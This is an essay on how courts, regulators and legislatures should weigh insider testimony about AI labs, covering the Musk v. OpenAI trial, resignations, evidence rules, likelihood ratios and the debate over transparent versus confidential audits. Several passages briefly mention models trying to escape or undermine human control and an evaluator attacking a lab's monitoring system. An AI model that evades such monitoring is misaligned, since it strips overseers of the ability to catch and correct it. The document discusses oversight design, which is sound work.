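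### Under oath in Musk v. OpenAI

Former employees choose what to write about when they resign, but in court they have to answer the other side's questions and can be prosecuted for lying. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

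Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, confirmed that his 2023 memo to the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Former board member Helen Toner said in video testimony, reported by Click2Houston (2026), that the board's concerns included Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight.

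Three senior people, Sutskever, Murati and Toner, made similar criticisms of Altman, but they did not reach them independently. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Toner said Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. Toner's evidence about how Altman treated the board adds more than her evidence about how he treated his executives, because the directors could see his treatment of the board for themselves.

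Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of this stake, which would have let them question him more aggressively. The judge refused, but gave both sides extra leeway. The stake gave Sutskever an obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so his confirmation of the memo is more believable than it would be from someone without one, although he has also founded a competing AI company.

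RTÉ reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, so the memo was not impulsive. But someone who spends a year collecting examples of dishonesty may not record the times when the other person was honest.

Witnesses for OpenAI had interests too. Under cross-examination, OpenAI witness Achiam acknowledged a stake worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). OpenAI also played part of Murati's recorded testimony to show that its leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment. Because both sides used her testimony, she is less likely to have shaped it to help one of them.

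News reports of testimony can be unreliable even when the witness is careful. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she used the same two words about Musk. She may have said it of both men, or one report may be wrong. Only the transcript or recording would show which.

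Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk plans to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to colleagues in 2023, because Musk's lawsuit was about the company's mission.

### Events, judgements and forecasts

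A former employee can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it helps to separate accounts of events they saw or heard from judgements about a lab's culture and from forecasts.

| Claim | Kind | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms put earned shares at risk (Kokotajlo) | Event | Confirmed by company documents |
| OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power (Leike) | Event | Supported by other insiders; no usage records published |
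| Researchers at Anthropic privately fear extinction (Coxon) | Event | Supported by several colleagues; no survey of staff |
| Altman told executives contradictory things (Murati) | Event | Sworn and partly documented; Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| OpenAI discouraged research on AGI risk (Kokotajlo) | Judgement | Similar to a later complaint from another team |
| OpenAI's culture is broken (Robinson) | Judgement | Contested; OpenAI points to its improvements |
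| Neither company acts responsibly (Coxon) | Judgement | Contested; Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best |
| OpenAI's failures will grow with its models (Robinson) | Forecast | Fits the Hugging Face attack, but needs more time |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Coxon) | Forecast | Not yet testable |

Leike's claim shows that even accounts of simple events can need careful checking. He said his Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, had been "struggling for compute". According to Lawfare, OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Fortune later reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised amount. But the pledge covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company had four years to provide it. The team could therefore have been badly short of compute in early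 2024 without OpenAI having formally broken its promise.

Judgements of culture are harder to confirm, but they still have some value. Over twelve launches, Robinson had many chances to see what happened when a safety problem threatened a deadline. If he described three of those occasions, other people could compare their memories or look for the emails. The word "broken" gives them little to look for, and people who were there might agree on every fact and still choose a milder word.

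Lab staff have seen unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in predicting what models will be able to do next year. Their advantage is much smaller in predicting whether AI will cause human extinction, because that also depends on governments, competitors and unsolved scientific problems. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is not far from the second answer, although he has seen much more advanced models.

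His forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If humanity survives to 2036, someone who gave extinction a 12% chance can fairly say that survival was always more likely.

### What a sacrifice proves

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. This is a good answer to people who think labs exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful, because someone trying to promote Anthropic would probably have stayed until the shares vested.

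But people who are sincerely mistaken would make the same sacrifice as people who are right. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He made his case publicly, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He gave every sign of believing his claim, but very few experts agreed with it.

A large sacrifice may be slight evidence of accuracy, since people with a lot to lose have a reason to check their facts first. But for someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030, shares that will pay out over many years are worth less, so giving them up hurts less than it seems. People who have given up a fortune for a belief may also find it painful to admit that it was wrong.

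The size of a former employee's sacrifice also needs checking. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still owns shares in OpenAI. Because he could lose money by criticizing OpenAI, that criticism is a little more credible, and his criticism of its main competitor is a little less so. Kokotajlo risked losing a fortune, but OpenAI eventually let him keep it. People who leave may also gain attention, donations or a more influential job. None of this shows that either man spoke for money, but "gave up his equity" omits what each man kept and what he may have gained by leaving.

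Employees who stay can also risk money by criticizing their employer. Hubinger said that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for its most important problem. Nolan reports that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. If Hubinger owns shares, as lab staff usually do, he was speaking against his financial interest. He can also see what the company does next, unlike Coxon.

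Public attention is an even worse guide to accuracy than personal sacrifice. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's 2024 complaint had 6.1 million and Sharma's had about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon resigned. He also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

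The reputation of the person who leaves is a better guide, though still a limited one. J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows Robinson, described him as wise, principled and pragmatic. Matias (2026) argued that people should act when someone like that decides he can't fix a problem from the inside. If Robinson is pragmatic, he probably wouldn't leave over a trivial dispute. But Matias's description is a friend's opinion, and sensible people at OpenAI have seen the same problems and decided to stay.

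### Should worried staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks employees who prioritize safety should leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he argued that safety work at the labs was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that each company must win because the others would behave worse.

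Bengio also doubted that insiders can judge their own situation well. He admitted that for years he had dismissed warnings about AI, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue the research he loved. If that happened to a university professor, it could easily happen to an engineer with several million dollars in shares. Reassurance from people who stay therefore calls for caution, as do complaints from people who leave with a grievance.

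Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and his letter says that organisations like it need more people. He was open about this, and he would be unlikely to recruit people for work he thought was useless.

The main argument for staying, which Bengio partly concedes, is that staff have far more information and resources than the public. When an employee leaves, the lab loses someone who might notice a problem, and evaluators lose someone inside they could interview. Coxon's departure shows the value of having both former and current employees as witnesses. He could speak freely because he had left, but people took him more seriously because Hubinger and Marks were still inside and could confirm what he had said about their colleagues. If all three had resigned on the same day, the warning would have drawn more public attention, but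 fewer people could have reported what happened afterwards.

The argument is much weaker for people who never tell outsiders what they see. A worried engineer who keeps quiet for three years and refuses to meet evaluators adds nothing to public knowledge. She may still do some good by fixing problems, but she could also be making a dangerous product look respectable.

How much the public loses when a researcher leaves therefore depends largely on the job. Someone who writes risk reports or answers evaluators' questions is hard to replace, if the lab lets them do it honestly. Someone who mainly makes models more capable gives the public little by staying, so Bengio's case for leaving is strongest in that case. For someone like Robinson, the loss would depend on who wrote the next safety report. If his successor was just as candid, the public would gain Robinson's essay and lose very little.

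Benton wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He left Anthropic but still wanted inside knowledge, so he decided to join METR, which might be able to look inside several labs. He will bring a recent understanding of how Anthropic works, but METR will have to decide how soon he can assess his former colleagues, and he will see only what the labs agree to show him.

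## How should a court, regulator or legislature weigh insider testimony?

Outside evaluators see only what a lab agrees to show them. Courts, some regulators and committees of Congress can demand more, but they often need an insider to tell them what to demand. They then have to decide how much to believe that person.

Suppose a former engineer tells California's attorney general that her lab released a model in March without a biosecurity test that its safety framework required. She adds that managers knew and that the lab does not take safety seriously. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so if she is right about the test, the lab may have broken the law.

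### Six steps, in order

An investigator could work through her testimony like this:

1. Split the testimony into single claims. The engineer has made three, and she could be right about the test and wrong about the managers. Her claim about seriousness is too vague to check, so the investigator should ask which incidents made her think so and treat each one as a separate claim.
2. Ask whether she could have observed each thing. She can be sure that she did not run the test herself. She can be less sure that nobody did, because a colleague might have run it at the weekend. If she heard about it over lunch, the investigator needs to talk to whoever told her.
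3. Identify the interests on both sides. The engineer may resent the lab or work for a competitor, but she may also own shares that would fall if people believed her. A manager who says the test took place may own more shares, and could lose his job if it did not.
4. Look for records. The best ones date from before anyone expected an investigation, such as the test log, the bill for computing time and the testers' messages to one another.
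5. Check whether witnesses share a source. If two more former employees tell the same story, the investigator should ask when and from whom each of them learned it. All three may have heard it from one tester.
6. Ask what the lab could show if the claim were false. A lab that ran the test should have a results file and at least one person who remembers running it. If it produces both, the engineer is probably mistaken.

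If the lab produces nothing at the last step, her claim becomes more likely, but how much more depends on how the lab usually responds to such requests. A refusal is suspicious if the lab has handed over the logs for every other test, but means little if it refuses all such requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI labs, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification. It also recommends a fair process for settling disputes about what counts as adequate, since some refusals protect real secrets.

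### Rules that courts already use

American courts have rules that govern much of how they weigh insider testimony. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) prints the rules that federal courts follow.

For the second step, Rule 602 lets a witness testify about a fact only if there is enough evidence to find that she has personal knowledge of it. Under the official note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, she must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and actually observed it.

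Courts also restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it says. Rule 801 makes an exception for what employees say about their own jobs when it is used against their employer. If a tester told the engineer over lunch that his team had skipped the test, she could repeat the remark in a case against the lab. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, an evaluator who heard the same remark could not publish it without the company's attestation or independent proof, so a jury might hear something that readers of an evaluator's report would not. The exception covers only what people say while the lab employs them. Someone who wrote a statement a week after leaving would normally have to come to court and testify.

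Rule 804 allows some statements against the speaker's own interest, but only when the speaker is unavailable, for example because he has died or the court cannot make him attend. The statement must have threatened the speaker's money or legal position so clearly that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A tester's private email admitting that he had faked a result would probably meet this standard. Such a statement also deserves extra weight outside court, though, like a former employee's sacrifice, it is better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy.

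Cross-examination tests a witness's interests and memory. The lab's lawyer can ask a former engineer about her new employer, and the state's lawyer can ask a manager about his shares in the lab. Both lawyers can use leading questions, which suggest the answer and make it harder for the witness to be vague. They can also confront a witness with an earlier statement that differs from her testimony.

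The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) expanded the use of those earlier statements as evidence from 1 December. Suppose a former tester tells a podcast that the lab skipped a test, then settles a dispute with the lab and testifies that the test took place. The jury can now treat the podcast statement as evidence that the lab skipped the test. Previously, the statement usually had to be sworn to be used this way. Otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, lawyers could use it only to attack the witness's credibility. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which recommended the change, described the old exemption as very limited. The new rule should be valuable in cases about AI labs, where witnesses may change their accounts when their contracts change.

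Expert opinion must meet a stricter standard. The engineer can say as an ordinary witness that nobody on her team ran the test, but whether the untested model could help someone make a dangerous virus is a question for an expert. Under Rule 702, whoever calls the expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) recounts the six years of committee work behind the current wording. Years of work at a lab could make someone an expert, but that alone would not make the opinion reliable. A forecast that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone would be hard to admit under this rule, even from a well-informed forecaster, because nobody has a tested method for producing such a number.

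Judges have two more tools that would help with AI cases. They can keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, so that nobody changes their account to match what they hear, although witnesses may already have talked before the trial. They can also appoint their own expert and, in most civil cases, decide how the parties split the fee. Neither side chooses that expert alone, as in Gujarat's reform of factory audits.

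### Why a legislative hearing is weaker

Most of these protections disappear when the engineer testifies to Congress. During the House inquiry into the January 6 attack, Broderick (2022) pointed out in *Hearsay?* that the Rules of Evidence do not apply to congressional committees. A witness there can pass on rumours and give opinions that no judge has screened.

The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes that most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, though they do so more often in investigations. Lying to a committee can be a crime even without an oath. The limited time for questions is a bigger weakness. Each member gets five minutes with each witness, which is barely enough to establish what an engineer's job was. A committee can allow each side up to 30 minutes of extended questioning, as the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) explain,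 and can let its staff ask the questions. A committee would probably learn more from half an hour of questioning by a lawyer who has read the lab's safety framework than from six unrelated five-minute turns.

The lab would have no right to question the engineer at a congressional hearing. In 1968 a Senate subcommittee summoned Jeff Fort, the leader of a Chicago street gang, and his lawyer asked to cross-examine other witnesses. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Jeff Fort* (1971), the chairman denied the request as unauthorised. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960) that the federal Civil Rights Commission could refuse cross-examination because it only investigated and did not decide anyone's legal rights. The same reasoning fits a congressional hearing, which cannot fine a lab, but it is less reassuring if Congress then bases a law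 on untested testimony.

Hearings are better at discovering where the evidence is. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of Watergate. John Dean, a White House adviser, told a Senate committee that President Nixon might have taped conversations in the Oval Office. The committee's staff followed up, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed that the taping system existed. The tapes then settled questions that would otherwise have depended on Dean's memory.

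A committee that hears the engineer should likewise ask what the test log is called, who keeps it and how long the lab stores it. It can then subpoena the log. Individual members of Congress cannot issue subpoenas, so a senator who wants the log would need the committee's support.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

People often misjudge the combined strength of several pieces of evidence. A likelihood ratio can help, because it measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the claim is that a lab skipped a test, a ratio of 3 means that an investigator would be three times as likely to hear the testimony if the lab had skipped the test as if it had run it.

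The calculation uses odds. If the investigator starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the lab skipped the test, that is one chance for and four against, or odds of 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.75 give 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Chance that the lab skipped the test |
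|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 (1 to 4) | 20% |
| One witness with a ratio of 3 | 0.25 × 3 | 0.75 (3 to 4) | 43% |
| That witness and an independent one of equal strength | 0.75 × 3 | 2.25 (9 to 4) | 69% |
| That witness and one who only repeats her | 0.75 × 1 | 0.75 (3 to 4) | 43% |
| That witness and a document with a ratio of 10 | 0.75 × 10 | 7.5 (15 to 2) | 88% |

The witness who repeats the first adds no evidence, because he would say the same thing whether or not she was right. Real witnesses often have some independent knowledge. If the second witness heard the story from the engineer but also noticed that the testing team was working on something else that week, his ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability to 53%.

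The starting figure should come from similar cases, such as how often inspectors find a required test missing when they check a lab's releases. Nobody has published such a figure for AI labs, so an investigator would have to use one from another industry or try several.

The witness's ratio depends on two guesses. If the lab skipped the test, perhaps 30% of people in the engineer's position would report it, since many would keep quiet. If the lab ran the test, perhaps 10% would still claim it had been skipped, through error or malice. Dividing 30 by 10 gives 3. A regulator with good files could estimate the ratio from past cases instead. If 20% of all releases lacked a required test, and 43% of the releases that drew a complaint like this one did, the implied ratio would also be 3.

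The document's ratio can be more solid. Suppose the document is the lab's test log, which has no entry for this test. If staff log 90% of the tests they run, the entry would be missing 10% of the time when the test took place and always when it did not, so the ratio is 10. An investigator could check the 90% figure by sampling tests known to have happened and looking them up in the log. Courts also accept this kind of reasoning, since Rule 803 lets them treat a gap in regularly kept records as evidence that something did not occur.

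If the engineer's only reason for believing the lab skipped the test is that she saw the same log, her testimony and the log are one piece of evidence. The log gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or a 71% probability, that the lab skipped the test, with or without her testimony.

The result also depends on the investigator's initial estimate. Given both the witness and the document, an investigator who began at 5% would end at 61%, and one who began at 40% would end at 95%. They would still disagree, but both would now think the lab probably skipped the test.

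The probability required depends on the decision. An investigator could reasonably ask for the log at 20%, since asking takes little effort. An American civil court generally needs a claim to be more likely than not, and on these figures one witness would not meet that standard. A criminal court would want much more than 88%.

Courts have good reason to distrust such numbers in jury trials. In 1968 California's supreme court overturned a robbery conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied invented probabilities for features such as a beard and a moustache, treating them as independent even though men with beards often have moustaches too. The arithmetic is safer when investigators use it to check their own reasoning. In this example, it would lead them to look for the log before looking for a second witness.

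### Cotra's case against opaque judgement

The engineer's main claim is about whether something happened, but many important claims about labs are expert judgements about risk, such as whether a lab's monitoring would catch a model trying to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot rest on such judgements when outsiders cannot see the evidence.

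Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that labs' claims about safety are too general to prove or disprove. She thinks an effective response will probably need shared technical standards enforced on every company, but people cannot agree on standards until they know what labs do now and how well it works. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort on verifying labs' existing claims and more on producing new evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can.

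She expects three benefits. Companies could copy and test one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public reports because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from speed than lab employees, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one.

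METR's influence depends on people trusting its judgement, so Cotra is arguing partly against her employer's interest. She also has direct experience of the problem. Her Planned Obsolescence essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR gathered information for its early-2026 report on four companies. METR had to justify in advance how each question related to risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

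Secrecy also limited discussion inside METR. For months, only a few of its staff could see all the information the companies had provided, and new considerations came up as soon as they could talk to more people. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March hid his progress from his manager for three weeks.

The law on expert witnesses gives Cotra some support. It lets them state an opinion without first explaining the facts behind it, but the other side can demand those facts in cross-examination. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not demand the facts behind it.

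### The case for confidential review

Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, by contrast, argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and mean little without expert interpretation. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers on controlled terms, and other people rely on the conclusions without seeing all the information behind them.

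Publication can do harm. Criminals and governments already misuse AI, and a full account of how a safeguard failed could help them defeat it. Labs withhold parts of their analysis of biological and chemical threats for this reason. Even a list of test questions can be dangerous if the answers would help someone build a weapon. A published test may also stop working, because a lab could train its next model on it, deliberately or by accident. Publication can also help rival labs, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment.

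Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend giving the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has attested is fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far a conclusion depends on the company's word. At the lowest level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At the highest, auditors could detect deliberate deception, though Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

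This would partly address Cotra's worry about judging the evaluators. Under the proposal, another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps, and a public oversight body could punish bad auditors. But independent scientists would still have to trust the system, and other labs would learn little from it.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Cotra accepts some redactions and concedes that complete openness would destroy companies' intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face incident but withheld its prompts and code. Brundage and colleagues think labs could and should publish more than they do.

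They differ mainly over whether anyone knows enough to audit. A financial auditor can work in private because accounting standards already define accurate accounts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no such generally accepted criteria. Confidential review therefore suits the engineer's claim, since a trusted person could look at the log and report whether the lab ran the test. It is much less suited to deciding how good a monitoring system must be, because the experts have not agreed on that and will need to see one another's evidence to do so.

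A legislature could help by deciding which evidence labs must publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that transparency begins with requiring industry to publish information under clear standards that policymakers develop. For example, a lab could publish how often its monitoring missed planted attacks without explaining how the missed attacks worked.

### Comparing the remedies

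| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators | One team may notice what another missed | All of them may rely on the same data from the lab |
| Published dissent | Readers learn that informed people disagree | Readers may not see the evidence that would show who is right |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | An official with a public duty sees the full evidence | The public has to trust the regulator |
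| Power to compel records | The lab cannot simply refuse | Staff may not have made or kept the records |

Several evaluators are most useful when they gather evidence separately. If three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find it. If all three depend on the same incomplete data, that chance could stay close to 60%. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies.

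Publishing dissent, one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, takes little effort and requires disclosing few secrets. An evaluator might write that two of five team members thought the monitoring was inadequate, and give as much of their reasoning as the redactions allow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a formal process for staff who disagree with its technical decisions. In a small team, though, readers at the lab could easily guess who dissented.

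Confidential disclosure works best for evidence that would help attackers. California already uses it to some extent. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The labs write the summaries themselves, so to check them the office would need the power to request the underlying evidence.

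That power would do most to resolve the engineer's case, because the log is stronger evidence than another witness and a regulator could examine it without publishing it. It would help less with a disagreement about risk, where several evaluators and published dissent would work better.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Bounties would bring in more reports but might also attract more false ones, which would lower the likelihood ratio of each report. Paying only after investigators find supporting records would reduce this problem.

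All of these remedies are weaker if labs do not keep good records. Auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. A legislature could similarly require labs to log every test their frameworks call for, record who approved each release, and keep these records for a fixed period.
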